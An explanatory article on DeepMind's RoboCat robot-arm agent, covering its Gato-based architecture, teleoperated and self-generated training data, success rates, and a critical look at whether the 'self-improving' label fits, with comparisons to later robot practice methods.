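# RoboCat and DeepMind's claim of a self-improving generalist robot agent

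## What is RoboCat, and how does its training loop work?

RoboCat is a neural network that controls robot arms. Google DeepMind, an AI research laboratory, announced it on 20 June 2023 and called it "self-improving" because some of its training data came from arms that earlier versions of the network had controlled. People first demonstrated a new task by operating an arm remotely. A copy of the network then attempted the task thousands of times on real arms, and DeepMind trained the next version on the recordings. Most of the tasks would be easy for a child, such as lifting a banana, stacking one block on another, or pushing a gear onto a peg.

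The loop was DeepMind's answer to a shortage of data. Progress towards general-purpose robots was slow partly because real-world training data is slow to collect, according to *RoboCat* (2023), the Google DeepMind blog post that announced the model. Developers of language models could use text that people had already written. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (roughly, word fragments) of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock. A robot recording has to pair the camera video with the motion commands sent to the motors, and ordinary video lacks those commands.

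Such recordings are usually made by teleoperation, in which a person steers the arm through the task with a control device while a computer logs everything. This occupies a robot and a person for the whole recording. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimates that a human would need about 100,000 years to read and view the training data of a large vision-language model, while the largest teleoperated dataset then on record held about one year. Human reading time is an odd way to measure robot data, but even if it overstates the gap by a factor of a hundred, a thousandfold gap remains. The shortage has continued since RoboCat. In late November 2026, many robot models still trained on data from too few kinds of setting, according to Caixin's *具身智能训练面临数据瓶颈 行业探索多样化采集* (2026).

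### The model

RoboCat is based on Gato (Spanish for "cat"), which DeepMind presented in May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes training one network on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, chat and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. To train a single network on such different tasks, DeepMind converted every kind of input and output into a single stream of tokens. It limited the network to about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, so that it could run fast enough to control a robot.

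RoboCat keeps Gato's architecture but drops the chat and caption data. In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, the roboticist Eric Jang (2023) guessed that nobody could tell whether the games and pictures had helped Gato with robot tasks at all, so DeepMind reran the study with data closer to those tasks.

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a transformer (the kind of network behind large language models) with 1.18 billion parameters. People specify a task with a goal image, a photograph of a scene in which the job is already done, rather than with written instructions. For "insert the apple into the bowl", any picture with the apple inside the bowl will do, and the robot arm need not reproduce that exact scene. This limits RoboCat to tasks whose success can be judged from the final state, which rules out a task like stirring a pot for a minute.

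Each arm stands in a cage over a basket 25 centimetres square. At every time step the network receives two camera images of the basket, the goal image, and readings from the arm, such as its joint angles and how far the gripper is open. It outputs an action, which specifies how fast the gripper should move and turn in each direction and what its fingers should do. The network is a policy $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g_t)$, a rule that gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observations $o_t$ and the goal image $g_t$.

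Different robot bodies, or embodiments, need actions of different lengths. The real Sawyer arms in the project took five numbers per action, the Panda arms seven, and a KUKA arm with a three-fingered hand fourteen. A transformer can easily handle this because it produces its output one token at a time. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022) explains that Gato samples action tokens until it has as many as the robot needs, the robot moves, and the cycle repeats with new observations. Jang considers this a better way to scale to hundreds of robot types than building a separate output module for each.

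Camera images must be converted into tokens before RoboCat can process them. DeepMind did this with a VQ-GAN, a separate image-compression network. Its encoder turns a picture into an 8-by-8 grid of numerical vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so 64 codebook entries represent the whole picture. DeepMind trained the VQ-GAN before the main network, using everyday photographs, game and simulation frames, and robot images, and then froze it. Because the encoder no longer changes, engineers can convert every image once, in advance, which makes training the main network faster.

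Gato's own image encoder did better on most groups of training tasks, but the VQ-GAN generally did better on tasks held out of training. The held-out tasks matter more for a system that must keep learning new ones.

The network's context holds 1,024 tokens, or roughly three time steps, which is about a third of a second at ten actions per second. Every step includes the goal image, so the goal is always in the context, but an event from two seconds ago can affect the next action only if its effects are still visible in the scene.

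The network is trained to assign high probability to the action tokens that come next in a recorded episode (one attempt at a task) and to the image tokens that the camera produced five time steps later. The training objective doesn't measure whether the arm completed its task. The method is behaviour cloning, or imitation of recorded actions, so any skill the network acquires has to come from the recordings and the goal images attached to them.

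Gato had no image-prediction term. Bousmalis and colleagues added it after testing much smaller networks in simulation. They chose to predict five steps ahead because consecutive frames look almost identical, which makes the next frame too easy to predict. Compared with predicting tokens of the current image, this improved performance on held-out tasks by half in relative terms, while predicting further ahead reduced the gain. Predicting tokens rather than raw pixels mattered even more. A network that predicted pixels did just as well on its training tasks but failed completely on the held-out ones, apparently performing some other task regardless of the goal image. Jang concludes from these results that a network that has to preserve as much information as possible about its data is more likely to hold something useful for a later task.

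### Where the recordings came from

Most of the simulated episodes came from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. DeepMind trained a separate expert this way for every variant of every simulated building task. The experts received each object's exact location from the simulator, information that a camera-based system doesn't have. DeepMind deleted this information from the recordings, so RoboCat had to imitate the experts' movements from images and the arm's own readings. Reinforcement-learning experts were also transferred from simulation to the real Sawyer arms, where they supplied data for block stacking.

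For the second source, more than 100 teleoperators in four countries recorded over 4,000 hours of demonstrations. They used a desktop controller called a SpaceMouse and a web page that displayed an instruction such as "lift the apple". Some sat beside the robot, while others worked remotely through its cameras and succeeded less often. Some of the episodes they recorded were "shuffles", which left the objects in varied positions for whoever came next. Bousmalis and colleagues found that these made the trained network more robust.

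Reinforcement-learning experts move smoothly and efficiently, while human operators make quick movements with pauses in between. Simulation produces episodes far faster than hardware does, so after a million training steps DeepMind halved the weight of all simulated data to focus the rest of the run on real arms.

The remaining source is self-generated data, which consists of episodes that fine-tuned copies of RoboCat recorded on real robots. These episodes resemble the human demonstrations, including their pauses, because the copies had learned from human demonstrations.

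### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with a generalist, a single network trained on all the tasks so far. To add a task, teleoperators first record 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of it. Engineers then fine-tune a copy of the generalist, continuing its training with the same objective but using only the successful demonstrations of the new task. They found that leaving out failures works best when examples are few. The result is a specialist, which Google DeepMind calls a "spin-off agent". It can do the new task but may have become worse at the old ones, so it cannot simply replace the generalist.

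Next, the specialist controls real robot arms, making about 10,000 attempts per task on average. For each attempt, the system supplies a goal image from one of the demonstrations and records whatever happens. The specialist's parameters stay fixed throughout, so it does not get better, on average, with more attempts, although DeepMind calls this step practice. Bousmalis and colleagues collected these episodes by running long evaluations and saving the recordings.

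Engineers then attach goal images to the new episodes and merge everything into one larger dataset:

$$D_{\text{next}} = D \cup \bigcup_{y \in Y} \big( D_{\text{demo}}(y) \cup D_{\text{imp}}(y) \big)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset used to train the current generalist, $Y$ is the set of new tasks, and $y$ is any one of them. $D_{\text{demo}}(y)$ contains the human demonstrations of task $y$, and $D_{\text{imp}}(y)$ contains the specialist's own attempts at it ("imp" for improvement). The symbol $\cup$ means pooling two sets, and the large version repeats the pooling for every new task. The loop adds data to $D$ and never removes any.

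Finally, DeepMind trains a new generalist on $D_{\text{next}}$ with the same objective. The new network can learn the specialists' skills only from their recordings, since DeepMind doesn't average or copy their parameters into it. In principle, DeepMind also trains a new VQ-GAN on the enlarged dataset, but in the actual run it left the teleoperated fruit and vegetable footage out of the VQ-GAN's training images.

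In the published experiments, Bousmalis and colleagues ran the loop once, on eleven new tasks together: three kinds of block building and lifting each of four fruits and four vegetables. The specialists were copies of earlier models comparable to RoboCat-lim, a limited version trained only on block-building tasks.

### Failed attempts, success detectors and resets

Many of the episodes a specialist records are failed attempts. RoboCat's training makes use of them by treating the last frame of each episode as its goal image, which turns the episode into a correct example of how to reach that scene. Imitating failed attempts with their original goals would teach the network to fail, and discarding them would waste scarce robot time. The new goal is called a hindsight goal, an idea Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, and it needs no human labelling.

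Hindsight goals make failed episodes only partly useful. Suppose the gripper misses the banana and closes on empty air. With a hindsight goal, the recording becomes an example of how to reach a scene with a closed gripper and a banana on the floor of the basket. The model may learn something from it about how the arm moves or how objects roll when nudged, but the recording contains no lift, so the model has to learn lifting mostly from successful episodes.

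Successful episodes also get a second kind of goal image, the last frame of a different episode that succeeded at the same task. In the sampling scheme for RoboCat-lim, a successful episode is paired with this kind of image half the time and with its own last frame the other half. The second kind is closer to actual use, where the goal image always comes from another occasion, and it discourages the network from copying the image's exact layout. But it requires knowing which episodes succeeded, and with some 10,000 attempts per task, DeepMind wanted to automate the sorting.

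Each task has its own success detector, an image classifier that judges from three camera views of the basket whether the task is done. To create its training labels, crowd workers watch recorded episodes and mark the moments when the task changes from unsolved to solved, or back again. Software extends each mark forward to the next one, so every frame gets a label. An episode of 1,200 time steps usually needs fewer than five marks and often just one.

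The detectors are right about 90% of the time. Bousmalis and colleagues thought this too low for reporting results, so they had people count successes by eye in the final evaluations, but they accepted the errors inside the training loop. When a detector wrongly reports a success, an image of a failed attempt can end up among the goal images for that task. The paper does not report how much harm this does.

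The scene also has to be reset between practice attempts. Once a gear is on its peg, the robot can't practise inserting it again until the gear is removed, and writing a program to undo a task can be nearly as hard as solving the task. For the coloured blocks, DeepMind used a scripted routine to locate and move them. For most other objects it used policy pools, which are groups of tasks in which the end of one is a valid start for another. Removing a gear resets the scene for inserting it, and vice versa. With three gears to lift, insert and remove, a pool has nine tasks. Before each episode, the system uses the success detectors to check the state of the basket, then picks at random from the tasks that are possible in that state.

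Each reset is itself a recorded attempt at a task, so the robot spends no time only tidying up. The starting positions also vary more than they would with a fixed reset routine. Resetting is simpler still for lifting tasks, because a lifted object does not have to be removed from anything. The system can therefore run these tasks in some order without checking the basket.

### Lifting a banana

Bousmalis and colleagues publish episode counts for each task. In one task, a Panda arm has to grasp a banana from among other fruit and keep it off the floor of the basket until the episode ends, after 30 seconds.

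Teleoperators spent about 20 hours recording 2,320 successful demonstrations and 90 failed ones. The range in DeepMind's description of the loop is lower, at 100 to 1,000 demonstrations, because it refers to fine-tuning. The specialist trained on 500 or 1,000 successful episodes, but the dataset for the next generalist included every successful demonstration that people eventually recorded.

Working from goal images of a banana in the gripper, the specialist then succeeded in 4,556 of 10,908 attempts, or 42%, compared with 96% for the teleoperators. At 30 seconds each, the attempts add up to about 91 hours of robot time, more than four times the teleoperators' total. No one had to control the robots during these attempts, though people still had to label episodes for the success detector and keep the robots running.

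Before training, software trimmed the lifting episodes so that the last frame, which could serve as a goal image, showed the gripper and any fruit it held. Without trimming, the arm might already have risen out of view. Each of the 4,556 successful episodes could then be paired with its own last frame as the goal or with the last frame of another success. The 6,352 failures were paired only with their own last frames, called hindsight goals.

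The paper is not quite consistent about what went into the merged dataset. According to the text, the dataset includes failed practice episodes but not failed demonstrations. However, the total given for fruit lifting, 49,957 training episodes, is correct only if failed demonstrations are included. For the banana, the difference is only 90 episodes. Excluding them leaves 13,228 banana episodes for training the next generalist. Human demonstrations made up about a sixth of these, and about a third of the successful ones.

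## How well did RoboCat perform, and how much did its own practice help?

RoboCat's success rates ranged from 17% to 97% even on real-robot tasks in its training data. Data from its own practice probably helped, but only one small experiment isolates its effect. DeepMind's best-known figure, a rise in success rate from 36% to 74% on new tasks, reflects several other changes as well as practice.

Bousmalis and colleagues used 253 task variants, each a combination of robot, job and objects, so stacking red on blue and stacking green on red count separately. They trained the generalist on 240 variants and kept 13 for fine-tuning. The project used 36 real arms (17 Sawyers, 15 Pandas and 4 KUKAs). Most results are averages over 100 trials, each with a new starting position and a different goal image. With 100 trials, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage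 points, so small differences between individual tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Tasks the generalist had trained on

On real robot arms, the generalist removed gears from their pegs in 97% of trials, lifted gears in 94% and inserted them in 77%. It stacked a red block on a blue one in 80% of trials and a blue block on a green one in 45%. It lifted fruit and vegetables in 54% of trials each, and built a three-block tower in 23%. Its lowest score was 17%, for building an inverted pyramid, which requires balancing two blocks on a third that barely has room for them.

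Some of these tasks are also hard for people. Teleoperators completed the tower and the inverted pyramid about half the time, and they were worse than RoboCat at removing gears (84%) and no better at inserting them (77%). However, they succeeded in 95% of attempts at lifting fruit.

RoboCat scored 54% or less on every real-robot task family with self-generated practice data, and 77% or more on every family without it. This doesn't mean that practice did harm, because the tasks also differed in other ways. Teleoperators had recorded between 6,375 and 8,791 successful demonstrations of each gear task, which had no practice data, but only 424 to 3,162 of each practised task. DeepMind also tripled the weight of the gear data in training, and gear episodes lasted 120 seconds, compared with 30 for fruit, which left more time for a second try. Still, roughly 10,000 practice attempts per fruit did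 not make fruit lifting reliable.

### Tasks it had not seen

For the 13 held-back variants, DeepMind fine-tuned a separate copy of the final generalist on 500 or 1,000 demonstrations of each.

| New task | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | Teleoperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit into a bowl | 84% | 84% | 90% |
| Fruit out of a bowl | 64% | 72% | 89% |
| Wooden shape into its matching hole | 6% | 13% | 84% |
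| Wooden shape out of its hole | 70% | 82% | 88% |
| Lifting a gear with the three-fingered KUKA hand | 56% | 86% | 88% |

The KUKA result is impressive because the generalist had trained only on two-fingered grippers, yet 1,000 demonstrations brought the copy almost level with people. Shape insertion failed because the robot has to turn each piece to fit its hole, and more demonstrations barely helped. In June 2023, Bousmalis and colleagues reported 99% success at removing shapes after 1,000 demonstrations, but they reported 82% in the later, reviewed version of the paper.

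Adapting RoboCat to a new task took robot trials as well as demonstrations. To decide when to stop fine-tuning, engineers tested the copy every 5,000 training steps, with 25 robot trials each time, and then ran 100 fresh trials on the best version. Fine-tuning could last 50,000 steps, so choosing a version could take about 250 trials per task.

DeepMind compared RoboCat with 59 vision models, networks pretrained on large image collections and then fine-tuned on one robot task at a time. It picked the two that did best in simulation and tested them more widely. They came close to RoboCat on simulated stacking but did much worse on most real-arm tasks. Much of the difference comes from how much robot data each system was trained on. On one simulated stacking task, Swin-L, one of the two, scored 93% with more than 10,000 demonstrations, 49% with 1,000 and 6% with 500. RoboCat started from about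 four million robot episodes. The comparison therefore shows that earlier robot data reduces the number of demonstrations needed to learn a new task, but it does not test whether any of that data should come from practice.

RoboCat averaged 80% on a standard test of stacking blocks with real Sawyer arms, close to Gato's 78%. The gap between them varied widely across the five sets of blocks. RoboCat scored 87% to Gato's 58% on the first set, but 68% to Gato's 96% on the fifth.

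### The rise from 36% to 74%

In the announcement, Bousmalis and colleagues wrote that the initial RoboCat succeeded 36% of the time on unseen tasks after 500 demonstrations of each, while the latest version succeeded 74% of the time on the same tasks. They called this a "virtuous cycle", in which learning more tasks makes the network better at learning new ones. If RoboCat's own practice caused the rise, that would matter for arguments about feedback, because the system's output would have made its later learning more efficient.

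The announcement doesn't list the tasks behind the two figures, but they are probably the six fruit-and-bowl variants. The final model's scores on those six average 74% after 500 demonstrations, and the paper compares RoboCat-lim with the final model on the same six. Across all 13 unseen variants, the final model averaged about 56% with 500 demonstrations and about 65% with 1,000.

It isn't clear that the success rate on the KUKA hand rose much. The paper's text gives the rate for a fine-tuned RoboCat-lim as 69% in one place and nearly 80% in another, without giving the number of demonstrations used for either. The final model reached 56% with 500 demonstrations and 86% with 1,000.

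Even for the fruit and the bowl, the two models differ in much more than practice data. RoboCat-lim's only real-robot data came from Sawyer arms stacking blocks, but the fruit-and-bowl tests used Panda arms. For the final model, DeepMind added about 72,000 teleoperated episodes of real Panda arms lifting, inserting and removing gears. None of this was practice data, but it came from the same kind of robot as the tests and involved a similar skill. DeepMind also added about 707,000 simulated gear episodes and thousands of human demonstrations of fruit lifting.

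DeepMind also retrained the image encoder on a wider set of pictures, which included gears, simulated fruit and real footage of fruit and vegetables in the basket. The peak learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network's parameters, was twenty times higher for the final model than for RoboCat-lim. Any of these changes could account for part of the rise. In its announcement, DeepMind attributes the rise to a "growing breadth of experience", and in the chart caption it describes the final version's training as "extensive and diverse", with self-improvement as one part of it. That description is fair, but a reader who sees the two percentages under the heading "The self-improving generalist" could easily attribute the whole rise to practice.

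### The experiment that isolates practice data

Bousmalis and colleagues ran one experiment that separates the effect of practice from that of the other changes. They trained two smaller networks, each with 364 million parameters, on the RoboCat-lim block-building tasks plus 500 demonstrations of each of four new tasks: lifting an apple, a banana and a peach, and stacking blue on green. One network also received the specialists' practice episodes for those four tasks, and it did better than the other network on all four.

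This is the best evidence that the loop works. It shows that a generalist can gain from a specialist's recordings, even though most are failures and the specialist first learned from human demonstrations. Bousmalis and colleagues call the procedure "significantly better" than adding the demonstrations alone, but the text gives neither the size of the gains nor a statistical test. If practice made no difference and the four results were independent, the network trained with the practice data would still score higher in all four about one time in sixteen.

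The task results are not fully independent, because each network came from a single training run. Two runs on identical data can produce different skills, and a lucky run could do better on several tasks at once. The paper acknowledges that its results don't account for this, and explains that repeated runs would have kept the robots constantly busy. That is a real constraint for the 1.18-billion-parameter model, but repeating the small experiment two or three times would have taken far fewer resources and made the result much more convincing.

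The experiment also did not compare practice with additional human demonstrations. The network without practice data had 2,000 demonstrations of the new tasks, while the specialists recorded about 46,600 attempts at them. DeepMind does not say whether it used every attempt. If it did, the practice data took more than 400 hours of robot time, compared with roughly 18 for the demonstrations. Almost any sensible use of that much extra robot time should help, so a comparison with a smaller number of additional demonstrations would be useful. DeepMind eventually had the data for one, since teleoperators recorded 6,476 successful lifts of the three fruits and the experiment used only 1,500.

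The specialists' practice episodes may also reflect extra human demonstrations. If a fruit specialist had trained on 1,000 demonstrations rather than 500, a network trained on its practice episodes would benefit indirectly from demonstrations that the other network never received.

DeepMind also did not run a second round of practice starting from the improved generalist. One round can show that practice data is useful, but not whether the gains would continue, shrink or turn into losses as each new network trained on recordings made by the previous one.

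### The practised tasks in the final model

The specialists recorded 112,295 episodes across the eleven practised tasks, and a third of them were successes. All 112,295 together made up about 2.8% of the episodes used to train the final generalist and 43% of the real-robot ones. Their share of the total is small because about 3.8 million episodes came from simulation.

Neither percentage measures how much practice influenced the network, because DeepMind drew training examples by task. A task with few episodes could come up as often as one with many. If every task variant had equal weight, the task families with practice data would supply about a tenth of the examples drawn, including some human demonstrations. The actual weights differed because DeepMind gave gears extra weight and later cut back on simulated data.

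Comparing the new generalist with the specialists that produced its data is another way to judge the loop. Bousmalis and colleagues conclude that the generalist was similar or better in most cases. The practice rates in the table are calculated from the published episode counts.

| Task | Practice attempts | Success in practice | Final generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 9,633 | 33% | 50% |
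| Lift cucumber | 9,728 | 42% | 50% |
| Lift pepper | 9,339 | 24% | 49% |
| Lift potato | 9,870 | 28% | 67% |
| Lift apple | 14,175 | 57% | 40% |
| Lift banana | 10,908 | 42% | 59% |
| Lift peach | 13,534 | 18% | 57% |
| Lift strawberry | 2,366 | 8% | 60% |
| Stack blue on green | 8,012 | 52% | 45% |
| Build tower | 12,494 | 38% | 23% |
| Build inverted pyramid | 12,236 | 9% | 17% |

(The paper's list of final results has "lemon" where the episode counts and the discussion have "strawberry". The table assumes that they are the same task.)

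The generalist's success rate was higher than the specialists' practice rates on eight tasks and lower on three. Replacing eleven specialists with one network that beats most of them would be a good result, but the practice rates are only a rough measure of the specialists' ability. Some of the saved episodes may have come from early versions of a specialist, before further training improved it. The scoring may also have differed. People counted the final results by eye, while error-prone success detectors sorted the practice episodes. For the coloured blocks, an older scripted scoring rule missed some clear successes because it required the arm to finish at a certain height. The paper doesn't say which method produced the practice counts.

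The discrepancy can be large, as in stacking blue blocks on green ones. The specialists succeeded in 52% of practice attempts, but when DeepMind formally tested a RoboCat-lim specialist fine-tuned on 500 demonstrations of the same task, it scored 88%. The final generalist scored 45%, slightly below the practice rate but far below the tested specialist, even though its training data included thousands of extra attempts at the task. DeepMind wanted one network for everything, but that roughly halved the success rate here, so the specialist would have been better for anyone who needed only this task.

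The fruit results also make it hard to attribute the gains to practice. The largest improvement, from 8% to 60%, was on the strawberry, which had the fewest practice attempts. Only 195 of them succeeded, compared with 2,052 successful human demonstrations. The apple had the most successful practice episodes, 8,117, but its score fell. Four fruits are too few to establish a pattern, and a weak specialist leaves more room for improvement. Still, most of the strawberry gain probably came from the human demonstrations and from what the network learned by lifting other objects.

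### An outside assessment

Eric Jang reviewed the work within days of its release, in *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*. He led a team at the robotics company 1X that was building a rival "big model to do all the tasks". He was most impressed that DeepMind had made so many tasks work on several kinds of real robot, which researchers rarely attempt because the setup is so laborious. He thought none of the ideas were really new, but he considered the rigour valuable in itself.

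Jang noted that DeepMind's comparison with pretrained vision models did not include a network trained from random starting parameters on the same 1,000 demonstrations. He suspected that such a network might have matched the worst of the pretrained models. He also thought that better teleoperation was a neglected way to improve results, and that cutting a tower-building demonstration from 60 seconds to 30 would help more than almost any change to the algorithm.

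His main doubt was about reproducibility, which he considered a problem for all of robot learning, including his own work. He expected that if another laboratory repeated the project with a different-sized basket, it would get different results. DeepMind's own tests partly support this. A 364-million-parameter network inserted gears in 38% of trials when the base holding the pegs could slide around, and in 64% when engineers fixed it in place. For networks trained on a single gear task, adding two wrist cameras raised the insertion rate from 13% to 36%. These differences came from choices unrelated to self-improvement, but they are as large as many of the gains and losses in the table of practised tasks.

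## Is "self-improving" a fair description of RoboCat?

The label fits RoboCat in the narrow sense that copies of one version of the network recorded practice attempts, which helped DeepMind train a better version. People did almost everything else in the loop. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers often use the same terms for changes at different levels. "Self-improving" can mean at least five things: that a system produces its own training data, chooses what to practise, judges its own success, changes its own parameters or design, or repeats the whole cycle without help.

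### Who did each part of the work

RoboCat produced some of its own training data. Its specialists recorded their practice episodes without anyone steering the arms. But each specialist had first learned its task from human demonstrations, which also supplied the goal images for practice. Bousmalis and colleagues collected practice data only for tasks that teleoperators had already recorded, so the loop could add to those recordings but still needed people to make the first ones.

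DeepMind chose the eleven tasks to practise, and the paper sets aside how a system might explore or generate its own goals. Within a policy pool, the next task was selected at random, which was the closest RoboCat came to choosing. Its specialists made six times as many attempts at lifting the apple, their most successful task, as at lifting the strawberry, their least successful. A system that planned its own practice would probably have spent extra time on its weakest tasks.

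RoboCat also relied on separate success detectors to determine whether it had completed a task, and training a detector for each new task required new labels from crowd workers. Hindsight goals are a partial exception because they don't require a success detector.

Training changes the parameters of any neural network, so "changes its own parameters" is only interesting if the system starts or steers the training. Engineers fine-tuned RoboCat's specialists, merged the datasets, set the learning rate and trained the next generalist. The network could not alter its own architecture or training program. In *Takeaways from DeepMind's RoboCat Paper*, Jang counts 39 authors who worked for about a year on the infrastructure, data, training and testing. He does not list the self-improvement loop among the paper's scientific contributions.

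Nor did the cycle repeat unaided. DeepMind ran it once, and people decided when each stage began and ended.

### What DeepMind claimed

In the paper, fine-tuned copies of RoboCat generate data for training future versions, "a process we call self-improvement". RoboCat meets this definition, and the small experiment that isolated practice data gives some evidence of improvement. In ordinary usage, too, a pianist improves through her own practice even if a teacher chooses the pieces and judges her playing. Unlike the pianist, however, RoboCat's specialists did not get better while they practised.

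The strongest evidence against a broader reading of "self-improving" is in the paper's impact statement, where Bousmalis and colleagues write that RoboCat's self-improvement capabilities are "not autonomous" and that no learning takes place while the robots interact with the world. People start and stop data collection, frozen versions of the network practise, and the later training is ordinary supervised learning on a fixed dataset. In this discussion of safety, the researchers say that the loop partially implements reinforcement learning, which raises concerns of its own, and then explain how RoboCat differs from a system that learns as it acts.

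This statement was already in the June 2023 version. In its announcement that month, DeepMind nevertheless praised RoboCat's "ability to independently learn skills and rapidly self-improve". The arms practised without anyone steering them, but "independently learn" is hard to reconcile with "not autonomous". The paper's abstract more cautiously describes the method as "a basic building block for an autonomous improvement loop".

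Bousmalis and colleagues toned down some of their other language before the paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal, in December 2023. They changed the title from "A Self-Improving Foundation Agent" to "A Self-Improving Generalist Agent". "Foundation" suggests a base on which others can build a wide range of applications, which the paper now presents as an eventual aim. They also added the sentence "Our experiments demonstrate one successful iteration of this process" to the caption of the diagram of the loop. This is the most useful change, because the original caption could easily suggest that DeepMind had run the loop several times. The impact statement now says that performance in a controlled laboratory was promising but imperfect. However, "self-improving" stayed in the title, and the caption still describes an agent that "can iteratively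 self-improve".

Some press coverage claimed more than DeepMind had. The Independent's *Google's DeepMind unveils AI robot that can teach itself without supervision* described an agent "capable of teaching itself new tasks without human supervision", though it mentioned that people first demonstrated tasks with a human-controlled arm. It also reported that RoboCat had trained itself to perform 253 tasks and had steadily improved over an average of 10,000 attempts at a task. In fact, copies of RoboCat practised only eleven tasks, and their parameters stayed fixed while they practised. Someone who read only DeepMind's announcement could also have thought that RoboCat improved during practice, because the announcement did not mention that the parameters were fixed.

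Researchers still draw the line in different places. Han and colleagues name RoboCat among the robots that use experience to update their policies. Their scale has a level for any system that keeps what it gained from experience and does better on later attempts, and they record the amount of human help separately. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, another survey, are stricter. For "physical self-improvement", they require that:

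- the system's own improvement procedure makes a lasting change, with no person writing into its parameters, its code or that procedure;
- the change depends on what happened when the robot acted, either in the real world or in a physics simulator;
- the system scores higher afterwards on tests that the improvement procedure cannot read or modify.

RoboCat meets the second condition and arguably the third. It probably fails the first, because engineers decided what went into each round of training and ran the training themselves. On Zhou and colleagues' six-level scale, systems in which people still run the improvement loop are at the lowest level.

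### Why practice on real arms adds information

A network trained only on its own unfiltered outputs should generally learn nothing new, because it can already produce the actions it imitates. Suppose that, for some fixed goal, a network in situation $o$ picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. If engineers sample many actions and train a copy to imitate them, the copy that fits best has the same probabilities as the original. Sampling errors may make the copy a little worse, and there is no reason for it to get better.

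On a robot, however, each action also has an outcome that the network did not generate. Let $P(g \mid o, a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $o$ leads to scene $g$. Among the recordings that ended in $g$, the actions are distributed according to Bayes' rule:

$$p(a \mid o, g) = \frac{\pi(a \mid o)\,P(g \mid o, a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid o)\,P(g \mid o, a')}$$

The new factor $P(g \mid o, a)$ depends on things like friction, weight and the shape of a banana. Suppose a gripper approaches the banana from above half the time and from the side half the time. It succeeds in 60% of attempts from above and 20% of attempts from the side, so its overall success rate is 40%. Three quarters of the successful recordings show the approach from above. A network that imitates only the successful recordings will therefore approach from above 75% of the time and succeed in 50% of its attempts,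 without any new demonstration.

In the same example, repeating the process can't raise the success rate above 60% unless the network takes a new action, because an action with zero probability never appears in the recordings.

Hindsight goals sort the recordings in roughly this way, since they attach each action to the scene it actually led to. The success detectors add human judgement. Thousands of different images can show a lifted banana, and the crowd workers' labels let the system treat them all as the same achievement. Zhou and colleagues make the related point that a learned model of the world can propose changes, and a physics simulator can approximate contact between objects, but only the real world shows how a robot's actions turn out.

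Developers of language models use a similar method, often called self-training, in which they have a model generate many answers, keep the ones that pass a check, and train on those. The check, such as running code to see whether it works, supplies information that the model's own outputs lack. RoboCat's training differs mainly in that it also keeps the failures, with new goals attached.

The most similar method that Bousmalis and colleagues name comes from *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), by Ghosh and colleagues, who include the RoboCat co-author Coline Devin. In that method, a program tries to reach a goal, relabels the attempt with the state it actually reached, imitates the result and repeats. It can start from random behaviour, without human demonstrations, and it runs for many rounds. In those respects, "self-improving" describes it better than it describes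 RoboCat. Bousmalis and colleagues call their self-improvement step similar to this method, but they also describe the ability to self-improve as unique among the methods they surveyed. That claim comes in a comparison with other generalist robots, and it is reasonable only if it refers to using such a loop with a large network that controls several kinds of robot.

Imitating relabelled attempts can also teach a robot to repeat wasted movements. If an arm knocks a block around for 20 seconds before grasping it, the whole episode becomes an example of how to grasp the block. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) discusses RoboCat and warns that this kind of training can fail to improve a policy in important cases. It illustrates the general problem with imitation using a toy task in which a dot has to travel to a target, but every training example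 first visits five unnecessary waypoints. A network trained by imitation reproduces the detours. After further practice with a reward for getting closer to the target, it moves almost directly there.

### What later robots added

Ghasemipour and colleagues did most of this work at Google DeepMind and finished it in April 2024, ten months after RoboCat's announcement. They started from PaLI, a model with 3 billion parameters that had already learned from images and text on the web. Using human demonstrations, they trained it both to imitate actions and to predict how many time steps remained before the robot reached its goal. The robots then practised with reinforcement learning, using this reward:

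$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

Here $d(o, g)$ is the predicted number of steps from observation $o$ to goal $g$. If an action reduces the prediction from 40 steps to 38, the reward is 2. If the robot then drops the object and the prediction jumps to 60, the reward is −22. When the prediction falls almost to zero, the system counts the attempt as a success and ends it. A frozen copy of the model makes these predictions, while a program repeatedly updates a second copy, which controls the robots. Unlike RoboCat's specialists, this second copy improves as it practices.

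In the main real-world test, robots pushed coloured blocks around a table in response to written instructions. About 20 hours of practice on three or four robots raised the success rate from roughly 62% to 87%, and added only about 3% to the number of episodes. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran the test with 20% of the available demonstrations and again with 80%. Before practice, the two models did about equally well, so quadrupling the demonstrations helped very little. RoboCat's small experiment did not compare practice with additional demonstrations in this way, and the results here strongly favour practice.

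The team then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which was not in any of the robot data. The banana tends to spin when the robot pushes it in the wrong place. Eight hours of practice on two robots raised the success rate from about 63% to 85%, and the robots began to push the banana at its middle or tips.

People still had work to do. Researchers chose the tasks, and one operator watched all the robots and reset a station if a block fell off the table or the blocks hadn't been shuffled for five minutes. Someone also had to decide when to stop the practice, since success rates could peak and then fall. In a simulated task where a robot pushed a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully inserted, so the researchers added a reward from the simulator.

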